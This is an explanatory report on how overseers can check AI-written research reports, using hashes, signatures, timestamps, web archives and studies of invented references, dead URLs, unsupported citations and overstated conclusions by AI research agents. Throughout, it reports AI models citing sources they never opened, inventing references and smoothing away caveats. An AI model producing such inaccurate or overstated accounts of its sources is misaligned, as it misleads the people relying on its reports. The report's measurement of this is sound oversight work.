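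The Global Disinformation Index asked AI models whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. In one answer, Mistral Large said yes and cited the Russian defence ministry without a caveat. Claude Sonnet 5 also gave the ministry's claim, but added that it had found no independent confirmation, only Russian state media reports citing the ministry. Tracing reports to a shared source, as historians do with chroniclers who copied one another, is more useful to an overseer than a longer list of links.

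Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough. The Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, which cut the number of answers drawing on them from 30 out of 34 to one. But 10 answers still agreed with the false claims, compared with 13 without the list. The sample is too small to rule out that the list reduced agreement, but false claims can also reach a model through unlisted sites.

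### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

Drewe and whoever forged the Himmler papers both benefited because nobody had an independent record of what the files contained before the forgeries were added. For digital files, such a record takes little effort to make.

A *cryptographic hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, produces a 256-bit number, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one pipe's age from 41 to 14 gives a completely different one. A forger who wants an altered file with the original hash has no known method much better than trial and error among 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, or about 10⁷⁷. (Some older functions, such as MD5 and SHA-1, are no longer safe, because researchers have built pairs of different files with the same hash.)

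The water utility could have hashed its pipe survey in 2019 and given the hash to the town's auditor. The manager would now hash the archived file and compare the two results. If they match, nobody has altered the file since the auditor received the hash. A match doesn't show that the recorded ages are correct, since the surveyors could have guessed half of them. A mismatch shows only that something changed, which could happen if someone saved the survey in a newer format. The hash also has to be kept where a forger can't reach it, because anyone who can replace both the file and its hash can make them match.

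One hash held by an outside auditor can protect a whole series of records. In a hash chain, each new entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Changing entry 12 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in entry 13. To hide the change, a forger has to rewrite every later entry, and the final hash will then differ from the auditor's copy. This works for an archive's register of new documents and for the log of an AI agent's actions, but it can't reveal anything that was never entered.

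A *digital signature* links a file to a signer. The regulator keeps one number secret, its private key, and publishes a related number, its public key. To sign the guidance, the regulator's software hashes it and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. The manager's software then uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the guidance. If it does, someone with the private key signed exactly that text. The manager still has to know that nobody has stolen the private key and that the public key belongs to the regulator, which usually means trusting an organisation that issues certificates.

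A valid signature is no evidence that the guidance is correct. If the Hanover Gallery album had been a digital file, the Tate could have signed it in good faith after Drewe inserted his photograph.

The date on a computer file is easy to change. A *trusted timestamp* comes from an outside service instead. The utility sends the service only the hash of its survey. The service adds the current time, signs the hash and the time together, and returns the result. This proves that the survey existed by that time, though it may be older. A forger can get a timestamp for a forgery today, but would need the service's help or its private key to get one dated 2019.

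Timestamped scans from before Allen's visits would have tested his theory. If the letters had been missing from the scans, somebody must have added them later. If they had been there, experts could have compared the scanned letters with the ones in the files. The timestamp would not have shown whether the scanned letters were genuine.

### Media credentials and web archives

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard that combines these tools for pictures, video and sound. A camera or editing program writes a *manifest*, a list of statements about where the file came from. The statements may cover the device, the edits and any use of generative AI. The camera or program includes a hash of the file's content in the manifest and signs the manifest. A program that edits the file later can add its own manifest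 that refers to the earlier one. A viewer's software checks the signatures and hashes.

If the utility's inspector photographed a corroded pipe this way, a valid manifest would show that the signer had made those statements about that picture and that nobody had changed either since. It would not show that the pipe was in this town. A camera will also sign a photograph of a staged scene or a printed forgery. Screenshots do not carry manifests, and some websites strip them from uploads, so a missing manifest is weak evidence that a picture is fake.

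Independent web archives, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, keep dated copies of web pages on their own computers. If the regulator's page now includes an exemption that the AI did not quote, the manager can look for a copy from around the date of the report to see whether the exemption was already there. The archive may not have saved the page that week. If it did, the copy shows what the site sent to the archive at that time, assuming the archive is honest, but the site could have sent other visitors something different. Archiving a false claim also doesn't make it true, so a copy of the hot-dog ranking would be as false as the original.

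### Which records need securing

These tools cannot correct a record that was already false when it was protected. Houghton asks whether libraries could realistically authenticate rare items on arrival, and whether the risk would justify the effort. For most of the millions of documents already on the shelves, the answer is probably no. An overseer who refused to use any record without a protected history would therefore have to ignore most of what people know.

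The overseer can often use a second copy instead, provided that someone else has kept it. The duplicate catalogue in the National Art Library served the same purpose as a hash, and Valla used old copies of the *Decretum* in the same way. A forger would have to change a printed journal article in many libraries, so the article needs little extra protection, even though an index entry for it may be worthless.

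The pipe table on page 20 of the water report is much more exposed. It may exist in only one place, and the utility's staff, a contractor or the AI might have been able to edit it. If the AI could write to the table's folder, the manager should look for the surveyors' own copy before comparing figures.

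## Is it cheap and accurate to check that a source exists?

Published articles are hard to tamper with, so the manager of the water utility can look up citation 17. A program can do that in about a second for well under a cent. The best programs miss few invented references, but they also flag many real ones, which a person then has to check by hand.

### An audit of 111 million references

The estimate of 147,000 invented references comes from an audit that Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026. The audit covered 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers dated between January 2020 and August 2025. The papers came from four collections. Three hold preprints, which authors post before journal review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). The fourth was a random tenth of the recent journal articles in PubMed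 Central, a biomedical archive.

They searched for each title in stages, and the share without a match fell at each one.

| Stage | References still unmatched |
|---|---|
| Search two open databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex | 4.9% |
| Remove entries that do not cite academic work | 2.33% |
| Extract the remaining titles again and repeat the search | 1.54% |

Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe their search in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*. It accepted titles that differed from a database record by up to three characters, along with some looser matches. A small language model then picked out news articles, government reports and other non-academic entries. It also re-read references whose titles the software had garbled, for instance by recording the journal's name as the title.

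Searching Google Scholar resolved some of the remaining 1.54 per cent. A title that appeared there only in citations needed at least three to count as real, because a single citation might come from the paper that contained the invented reference.

The audit has two gaps that matter to an overseer. It left out the 18.2 per cent of references that had no title, and it did not cover non-academic sources, such as the regulator's guidance on page 9 of the water report.

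Some references had no match even before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Their share was small and fairly steady, and Zhao and colleagues treat it as a baseline of ordinary matching failures, such as foreign-language articles and badly formatted entries. The share started to rise in 2023 and rose fastest from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues count only the rise since November 2022 as invented references, after adjusting for changes in which journals people cite.

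| Collection | Excess over the baseline, August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The 2025 total of 146,932 includes a projection for the last four months, made by fitting a growth curve to the monthly counts and extending it to December.

Another audit of PubMed Central, published in *The Lancet*, found far fewer fabricated references than Zhao and colleagues did. It identified 4,046 among 97.1 million references, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The Decoder gives the rate at the end of 2025 as 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled had about 51 references each, so their rate of 0.27 per cent comes to nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers,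 or 27 times as many.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each team could check. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two methods. The *Lancet* team verified only references with a PubMed number or a DOI (a permanent identifier that publishers assign), which left out more than a fifth of the total. Invented references often have no identifier, so the excluded references may include most of the invented ones. Zhao and colleagues could have counted too many if people had begun citing more obscure real works after 2022, but the hand check described below makes a large overcount unlikely.

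Invented references are also thinly spread across papers, which makes them hard to catch with a spot check. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Well-known names don't show that a reference is real, because the real researchers named in invented references had on average 69 per cent more publications than those named in comparable real references.

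### How often a flag is wrong

A reference may be real even if a program finds no match for it. The work may be a chapter in an old book, or the program may have misread its title. The rates in the audit give a rough idea of how often an unmatched reference would be real.

Suppose that 0.39 per cent of references are invented, as on arXiv in August 2025, and that the audit's overall unmatched rates apply there too. The first database search flags 4.9 per cent of references. Even if those include every invented reference, 92 per cent of the flags are wrong. Removing non-academic entries brings that down to 83 per cent, and correcting the titles brings it to 75 per cent.

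For the references that Google Scholar also failed to match, Zhao and colleagues estimate the probability that a flag is right as

p = ε / (ε + u₀),

where ε is the excess in that period and u₀ is the baseline rate from before ChatGPT. If ε is 0.39 per cent and u₀ is 0.25 per cent, for example, p is 61 per cent and the other 39 per cent of flags are wrong. Their estimates for the four collections in the third quarter of 2025 lie between roughly 40 and 90 per cent. Even after all those stages, then, somewhere between one flag in ten and six in ten would accuse a real reference.

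To test these estimates, eight students searched the web, without using AI tools, for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections. In all four, the estimate fell within the margin of error of the students' results.

The formula also implies that a checker has no single error rate, because the share of its flags that are wrong depends on how many citations are invented. On the audit's assumptions, every flag before ChatGPT was wrong. If an AI invents one citation in ten and the baseline is still 0.25 per cent, about 98 per cent of flags are right. A flag from a lookup is therefore much more likely to be right for a report straight from an AI than for a published paper where people wrote most of the reference list.

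Flagged references take work to check. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, started with 464 suspicious references and could confirm only 30 as invented, in 14 papers. Its standard of proof was strict, so some of the other 434 may also have been invented. In one confirmed case, the title and conference were real but every listed author was wrong.

A check that looks at only one field can miss such mixtures. A Nature (2026) feature describes a citation with a title resembling that of a real preprint by Guillaume Cabanac, but with the wrong journal and a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. A title search might have accepted it. Other invented citations use a working DOI that belongs to a different paper, so a program that tests only whether the DOI works will accept them.

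### What existing review lets through

Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025 an estimated 2.2 per cent of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, several times the rate in accepted ones. But moderators rejected so few manuscripts that 78.8 per cent of the invented references still reached the site.

Journals did no better at catching invented references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3 per cent of the invented references survived into the journal article. The most influential journals had lower rates and the least influential had higher ones, but there was no clear pattern among the large majority in between.

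These figures are poor evidence against existence checks, because hardly anyone was doing them. arXiv's moderators often judge a submission by its title and abstract, and do not systematically check its references. The URL study described below summarises a survey of researchers in which 87 per cent said they always verify citations from an AI. Yet 42 per cent copied reference entries without checking them, and 77 per cent of reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

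In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used a program called RefChecker to do the lookups that reviewers had skipped. They counted a reference only if the work did not exist or the list of authors was substantially wrong, and ignored wrong years and venues. About one in twenty papers at the 2025 NeurIPS and USENIX Security conferences had at least two references that were probably invented. Some of these papers had won awards.

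### Checking web addresses

Many AI systems cite web pages by URL, which a program can test by requesting the page. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the URLs cited by ten models that had answered 100 research questions using web search. They also collected another 168,021 URLs by asking three newer models questions from 32 academic fields.

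A web address can fail because the AI made it up or because a real page has since disappeared. To tell these apart, Rao and colleagues looked up every dead address in the Wayback Machine. They classed an address as stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and as invented if it had none.

Between 5 and 18 per cent of each model's addresses were dead, and between 3 and 13 per cent were invented. The worst result came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its "deep research" mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report. It gave 113 addresses per question, and 13.3 per cent were invented. OpenAI's deep research system invented only 3.5 per cent, though another 6.6 per cent were stale. Four other OpenAI models had no stale addresses, so all their dead addresses counted as invented. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models composed addresses instead of copying them from search results.

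They call their figures lower bounds, partly because they did not count pages that blocked their program. But the archive test can also overcount, because it treats a real page's address as invented if the page disappeared before the Wayback Machine saved it, as they concede in a footnote. A real article may also be cited with an invented address, so an overseer should search for the title before concluding that the source is false.

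They then released their test as a free tool, *urlhealth*, which is 83 lines of code. It classifies each address as live, dead but archived, probably invented, or unknown. They gave it to the three newer models, which could run it while answering 435 questions and replace any address that failed.

| Model | Dead addresses without the tool | Dead addresses with the tool | Unknown with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
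| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The dead-address rates with the tool are for final answers. A separate breakdown of all proposed addresses classes 1.8 per cent of GPT-5.1's as "probably invented", so the claim of under 1 per cent may not hold for everything the model produced along the way. The tool helped GPT-5-nano, a weaker model, much less. The model ran the check but kept proposing addresses that had already failed, and 7.5 per cent of the addresses in its final answers were still not live.

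The unknown group is a bigger limitation because it covers 10 to 20 per cent of addresses. Most of these sites had refused the program's requests or limited how often it could send them. Academic publishers often do this, so the tool works least well on the kind of source that a scientific report cites.

Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown addresses in an automated browser that behaves more like a person's. It loaded a real page for 32 per cent and found 11 per cent dead. The other 57 per cent led to a paywall or another barrier on a working site. They count those as "not dead", but a barrier can appear even when there is no article behind it. A person with a library login could check whether the article exists in most of these cases.

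### Fabrication rates since 2023

Researchers began measuring how often models invent references soon after ChatGPT appeared. The table combines tests by Rao and colleagues and by Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, with three earlier tests they summarise, by Walters and Wilder, by Chelli and colleagues, and by Linardon and colleagues.

| Test | Web search | Model | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
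| Walters and Wilder, 2023, 42 topics | No | GPT-3.5 | 55% |
| | No | GPT-4 | 18% |
| Chelli and colleagues, 2024, medical reviews | No | GPT-4 | 28.6% |
| Linardon and colleagues, 2025, mental health | No | GPT-4o | 6% to 29%, depending on the disorder |
| Naser, 2026, four fields | No | GPT-5-mini (best of ten) | 11.4% |
| | No | Claude Haiku 4.5 (worst of ten) | 56.8% |
| Rao and colleagues, 2026, 100 research questions | Yes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (best of ten) | 3.0% of addresses |
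| | Yes | Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research (worst of ten) | 13.3% of addresses |

The tests used different subjects and prompts, so the table does not show a clean trend. Naser's audit allows fairer comparisons because all ten models got the same prompts. OpenAI's small model improved from one generation to the next, from inventing 45.3 per cent of its sources with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4 per cent with GPT-5-mini. Anthropic's small model got worse, from 48.8 per cent with Haiku 3.5 to 56.8 per cent with Haiku 4.5. Several of the ten were smaller, cheaper models, which may invent more than their companies' flagship models.

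Those rates are probably a little high. Naser looked up each reference in three databases, then had another AI with web search re-check 75 of the references the databases hadn't confirmed. Eight of the 75 turned out to be real.

Access to web search affects how often a model invents sources more than the model's generation does. The best model in Naser's audit invented about one reference in nine without search. Most of the models that Rao and colleagues tested with search invented fewer than one address in ten. Among the newest models they tested, the share of addresses that were dead was 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.1, 9.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures cover the full set of academic questions, before the models had the checking tool, and they include pages that had once been real. Companies have since released more capable models, which may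 do better.

Error rates also vary by subject. Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o invented 6 per cent of its references on major depression but 28 to 29 per cent on less-studied disorders. Rao and colleagues found that 17.4 per cent of the web addresses Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave on health were dead, compared with 4 per cent on mathematics.

Naser also tried two ways to screen references by comparing AI answers. When at least three models cited the same work, it was real 95.6 per cent of the time. When one model gave the same reference at least twice in repeated runs, it was real 88.9 per cent of the time. A lookup is better than either method because it takes about a second and does not depend on models making different mistakes.

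These rates help the manager decide whether to look up the citations before paying a chemist. In the earlier example, looking them up first saved time if more than one report in twelve contained a false citation. If a report has forty citations, each with the same independent chance of being invented, a rate of about one invented citation in 460 meets that threshold. At 3 per cent, the lowest rate in the URL study, about 70 per cent of such reports would contain at least one invented address. Checking first would clearly be worthwhile, even if many of the invented addresses were attached to real articles.

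The case is weaker for an AI that has already tested its own links. With the tool, 0.8 per cent of Claude's links are dead, so 27 per cent of reports would contain at least one. At Gemini's rate of 0.1 per cent, only 4 per cent would, and the manager would do better to automate the lookups or leave them until after the chemist's review.

### Comparing the detection tools

Badalova and Mayr tested five programs that check reference lists. They used three documents with 104 references, which they had verified by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 had a problem, such as a wrong title, mismatched authors, a broken DOI, or a source they could not trace. The last column of the table applies each program's error rate to a report like the manager's, with 39 good citations and one bad one.

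| Program | Problems missed, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 | False alarms to expect among 39 good citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 | 20 |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 | 19 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 | 15 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 | 29 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 | 11 |

RefChecker would almost certainly catch the bad citation but would also flag about 20 good ones, so any flag would have only a 5 per cent chance of being right. HalluCiteChecker would raise about half as many false alarms but would miss the bad citation nearly half the time. HalRef missed more bad citations than RefChecker and raised more false alarms.

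If an overseer has time to follow up, missing an invented citation is a more serious mistake than flagging a real one, because nobody will look at the missed citation again. On these results, RefChecker and CheckIfExist are therefore the better choices. At two minutes each, checking RefChecker's 21 flags by hand would take about 42 minutes, compared with 80 for the whole list. Checking first would then be worthwhile if at least one report in 23 were false, rather than one in twelve.

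These false-alarm rates are probably higher than an overseer would normally see. When Russinovich and colleagues ran RefChecker on whole conferences, it usually classed fewer than 1 per cent of references as probably invented, so it cannot have wrongly classed half of the genuine ones that way. Badalova and Mayr counted milder problems too, such as inconsistencies in publication status, and found that the programs often misread references in PDF files. With only three documents, one badly formatted reference list could also distort the results.

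The automated checker in the *Lancet* audit did much better, with a precision of 91 per cent according to CIDRAP, so about one flag in eleven was wrong. Its task was easier because it started with references that already had identifiers. Published tests may also fail to reveal some misses. Rao and colleagues report that another program, CiteAudit, judged 97 per cent of references correctly on artificial test cases but only 90 per cent on real ones.

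Checking that a source exists costs little. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one set of conference papers for about 4 US cents per paper, or a tenth of a cent per reference if a paper has forty. According to The Decoder, CiteAudit checks up to 500 references a day for free. Naser's lookups took a median of 1.2 seconds each, so the water report's forty citations would take under a minute. Almost all the remaining effort is the time a person spends on flagged references.

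### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have more to lose than most people from a false citation, and their opponents have a reason to check for one. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Their filing relied on court decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

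Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, sorts the errors in each case by type. For *Mata*, it lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Checking whether each source existed would have caught the ten invented cases, but somebody would have had to read the decisions to find the other eight errors.

The database grew from 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) to 712 by that December (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reports 2,184 on 10 October 2026. Most involve people who represent themselves, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. In the United States, Vaquill counted 885 such cases and 587 involving lawyers.

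An overseer cannot infer from this growth how often legal AI invents cases, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Charlotin includes only decisions in which a court discussed the problem, so the database omits false citations that nobody noticed. More judges and opponents may also be checking citations than in 2023.

Users of paid, specialised tools still need to check that sources exist. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which legal search systems hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time, although that research counted wrong and poorly supported answers as well as invented cases. The article also mentions a state court rule that now requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", which covers both kinds of error in *Mata*.

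Penalties vary widely. In US cases involving lawyers where a dollar amount was given, Vaquill found a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000, including awards of legal fees. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a California lawyer from an insurance case over fictitious citations and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in the other side's costs. Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted the problem promptly.

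### Sanctions from conferences and arXiv

Scientific conferences have begun to penalise invented references too. *HalluCitation Matters*, by Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, studied three leading language technology conferences, including ACL. According to the summary by Rao and colleagues, the share of papers with invented references rose from 0.28 per cent in 2024 to 2.59 per cent in 2025. At ACL 2026, final checks found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 papers that reviewers had accepted, and the organisers issued a statement on desk rejection (turning a paper down without further review). ICLR, a machine learning conference, has hired the company GPTZero to check submissions for fabricated citations, according to Fortune (2026).

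arXiv has gone further. Badalova and Mayr cite a 2026 news report in *Nature* that researchers who use hallucinated references will face a ban from the site.

False alarms do much more harm when a flag can lead to a penalty. If a program wrongly flags 1 per cent of real references, independently of one another, about a third of papers with forty real references will have at least one flag. Badalova and Mayr recommend that a person check the DOI, title, authors and venue of every flagged reference before anyone acts on it. A conference that automatically rejected flagged papers would punish many authors for citing an obscure book or a paper in another language.

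## How often does a real source fail to support the claim?

Even if all forty citations in the water report lead to real articles, the manager still has to open each article and check whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Published estimates of how often citations fail this check range from 1 per cent to about 75 per cent, and much of that range comes from differences in what researchers count as a failure.

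### The CiteTrace study

The largest measurement is CiteTrace, the dataset behind the suitability grid of Seo and colleagues. They took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on topics such as medicine, law, home repair and programming. In March and April 2026 they put every question to ten models with web search, from five companies, and gave no instructions about what to cite or how. After downloading the cited pages and discarding unusable text, they had 761,495 pairs, each consisting of a citing passage and its source.

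OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini classified each pair, and the classifications gave three scores from 1 to 5. The scores cover the source's purpose (an advertisement is a poor source for a factual question), whether the kind of source suits the subject, and whether the page supports the passage. A score of 1 or 2 is a failure. The failure rate was 30.6 per cent for support, 27.1 per cent for kind of source (38.3 per cent in medicine, law and finance), and 5.1 per cent for purpose.

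| What the grader found | Share of citations | Counted as a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| The page backs the passage | 61.2% | No |
| The passage overstates the page | 7.1% | No |
| The page contradicts the passage | 1.1% | No |
| The page has related content but makes a different point | 6.1% | Yes |
| The claim is not on the page | 24.5% | Yes |

Seo and colleagues describe the 30.6 per cent as distorting their sources, but in most of these cases the grader could not find the claim on the page. The figure also leaves out contradictions, which is odd, since the manager would rather have a source that doesn't mention lead than one with the opposite finding. Counting everything short of full support gives a rate of 38.8 per cent.

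A claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. In one example, GPT-5 cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for the statement that about 99.4 per cent of people infected with Covid-19 did not die. The grader failed the citation because the figure is not on the page, but simple arithmetic on the page's estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths gives 99.4 per cent. In another example, xAI's Grok correctly described the layers of an image-recognition system but cited a tutorial that does not mention them. The details came from the system's original paper.

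### Accurate citations of poor sources

The models whose sources backed them most often tended to choose less suitable sources.

| Company | Source does not back the passage | Unsuitable kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9% | 31.3% |
| Perplexity | 28.2% | 30.5% |
| Google | 31.9% | 31.4% |
| xAI | 41.6% | 24.7% |
| OpenAI | 43.8% | 11.7% |

Across the ten models, those with a higher rate of one failure tended to have a lower rate of the other (rank correlation about −0.85). Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, accurately repeated a fitness company's blog on exercising after giving blood, which is a weak source for medical advice. GPT-5 drew 42 per cent of its citations from official institutions, but the cited page often did not contain the claim.

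The data cover only five companies, though, and models from the same company behave alike, so the evidence for this pattern is mainly the contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI. The pattern also disappears in individual citations, where a citation that fails on one score is no more likely to fail on another. Nothing in the data suggests that a model has to do worse on one score to do better on another.

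The figures for each company may also partly reflect how the researchers extracted the passages. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the two sentences before each citation marker, but the citation may apply only to the second. For Anthropic, they used the "cited_text" field that the company's software returns. If that field holds the source's words instead of the model's, the passage will match its source automatically. In the fitness example, the passage and the source are nearly identical. Without Anthropic's models, the overall failure rate would be about 36 per cent.

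### The grader and the missing pages

To test the grader, three people each judged 200 of the pairs for support. The grader agreed with their majority verdict on 90.5 per cent of these pairs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The people agreed with each other about as well. The sample included extra examples of the rarer verdicts, so the grader's error rate on the usual mix of verdicts could be somewhat different.

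A bigger problem is that the researchers' program couldn't retrieve many of the pages. It retrieved 58 per cent of the web addresses, which covered 63 per cent of the citations. It failed on 68 per cent of forum addresses and 55 per cent of blog and social media addresses, mostly because the sites blocked it. About a quarter of the failures were PDFs and office documents.

Seo and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because forums and blogs are often unsuitable sources. That is a fair argument about suitability, although the missing PDFs count against it, since many are research papers and official reports. The argument doesn't apply to support, because a forum post can still back a sentence. The program also kept at most 50,000 characters of each page, roughly 8,000 words, so a claim supported only in the final chapter of a long report would count as missing.

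### Answers written from search snippets

A model can cite a page it has never opened, because search engines return a few lines of text (a snippet) with each result and the model may answer from those. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) measured what happens when models do this.

One test used 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as a footballer's club, a company's quarterly revenue or the wording of a drug label. Each has an old value, which the model may remember, and a new one, which it usually has to look up. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's lighter models, was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched once and opened none of the 18 results. It answered yes and cited PayPal's own website, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

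Luna opened no page in 53.6 per cent of cases when it used its normal live search. Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six set-ups of freely downloadable models the same ten saved search results for each fact, to compare the models fairly. One of the ten results always led to the right answer.

| What the model did | Outdated answers | Citations that contradicted the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% | 6.4% |
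| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3% | 2.3% |

Models may skip reading the page on particular kinds of question, so these rates alone do not establish that reading it prevents mistakes. A smaller experiment on 50 claims about athletes gives better evidence. When Google's Gemma model had to find the right page among the search results, it endorsed the outdated claim 14 times, each time without opening a page. When the researchers supplied the page, it made none of these mistakes. The smaller Qwen3-8B made 16 such mistakes when it had to find the page and still made 8 when the page was supplied.

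With the saved results, the cited page contradicted 1.0 per cent of Luna's answers and 1.8 per cent of GLM-5.3-Flash's, compared with 9.4 per cent of Qwen3-8B's. How often the models opened pages explains only part of this difference, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b almost always opened one and its rate was still 3.6 per cent.

Opening the source would have exposed most of the outdated answers. When the researchers asked direct questions and requested sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to up-to-date answers. The accountant could do this check, since it takes no expertise to see that a page names a different chief executive.

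### Why one study finds 30 per cent and the other 3

Pooled across the three rows of the table, 3.5 per cent of citations contradict the answer, about a ninth of the failure rate in CiteTrace. The gap is mainly due to how the studies define failure. Walters and colleagues count a citation as a failure only if the page contradicts the answer, whereas Seo and colleagues mostly count pages where the claim is missing. Contradiction is the closest the studies come to a shared definition, and by that measure CiteTrace has the lower rate, at 1.1 per cent.

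The tasks also differed. A footballer's club is a single value, usually near the top of the page. An answer about home repair may make several claims in two sentences, and the source may cover only some of them. Walters and colleagues had a person confirm every contradiction, while CiteTrace relied on a single small model. The choice of models matters too, since the rates differ about ninefold within the first study and nearly fourfold within the second.

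A citation may also be in the wrong place. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the citation immediately after a claim supported 30 to 46 per cent of claims, and that other pages cited in the same answer supported a substantial share of the rest. A check that compares each claim only with its own citation would reject the claims supported by those other pages, even though they are nearly as accurate. For ChatGPT, their average factuality score was 3.35, against 3.47 for claims supported by their own citation. If citation 17 doesn't mention lead, the manager should check 16 and 18 before rejecting the claim.

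### Citation accuracy in research reports

The water report is longer than most chatbot answers, so tests of deep-research systems are a closer match. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave 100 tasks written by specialists to four such systems and twelve ordinary models with search. An AI grader read each cited page and decided whether the page gave enough evidence for the statement. *ReportBench* (2025) and *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) ran similar tests. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models and failed any citation whose facts were contradicted by the page, absent from it or uncertain.

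| Test | Systems | Citations that support their claims |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Four deep-research systems | 78% to 90% |
| | Twelve models with search | 39% to 94% |
| *ReportBench* | OpenAI Deep Research | 79% |
| | OpenAI's o3 | 31% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Deep-research systems | 40% to 80% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Eleven commercial models | 39% to 77% |
| | Three open models | 24% to 51% |

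OpenAI Deep Research scores almost the same on the first two tests. Newer models do not score higher on the newer test, probably because it is stricter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fails on 13 per cent of citations in CiteTrace and on 41 per cent in the test by Onweller and colleagues. Rao and colleagues mention another 2026 benchmark, DRACO, on which the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality.

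Onweller and colleagues also varied how much searching a model could do. As the limit rose from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that passed fell from 79 to 17 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80 to 58. At every limit, over 90 per cent of the links worked and led to pages on the right topic. The researchers think the models lose track of which source contained what.

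Their scoring rules may account for part of the drop. A citation at the end of a passage has to support every uncited sentence before it, and when a sentence has two citations, each source has to support it on its own. A report that combines many sources will fail such a test more often, even if its author is careful.

### When each source supports its sentence but the conclusion goes too far

Checking citations one at a time can miss an overstated conclusion. For example, twelve of the forty articles might report more lead after a change of disinfectant, but five of those might report it only in pipes with a certain mineral coating. The report could describe each article accurately and still leave that condition out of its summary.

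In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this *smoothing*. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched all the cited documents for support and another searched them for limits and contrary findings. A third model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, with 3 or above counted as materially misleading. On the largest set of questions, 29 per cent of GPT-5.6 Luna's conclusions scored 3 or above, compared with 52 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 60 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research.

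These rates are less certain than they look, because when the model scored a conclusion 3 or more, a human annotator agreed only 62 per cent of the time.

The study also supports the finding about snippets. Luna had opened 19 per cent of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 only 2 per cent. When the researchers gave both models the full text of those documents and told them to match their conclusions to the evidence, the share of misleading conclusions fell from 29 to 12 per cent for Luna and from 61 to 25 per cent for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instruction alone reduced the share nearly as much.

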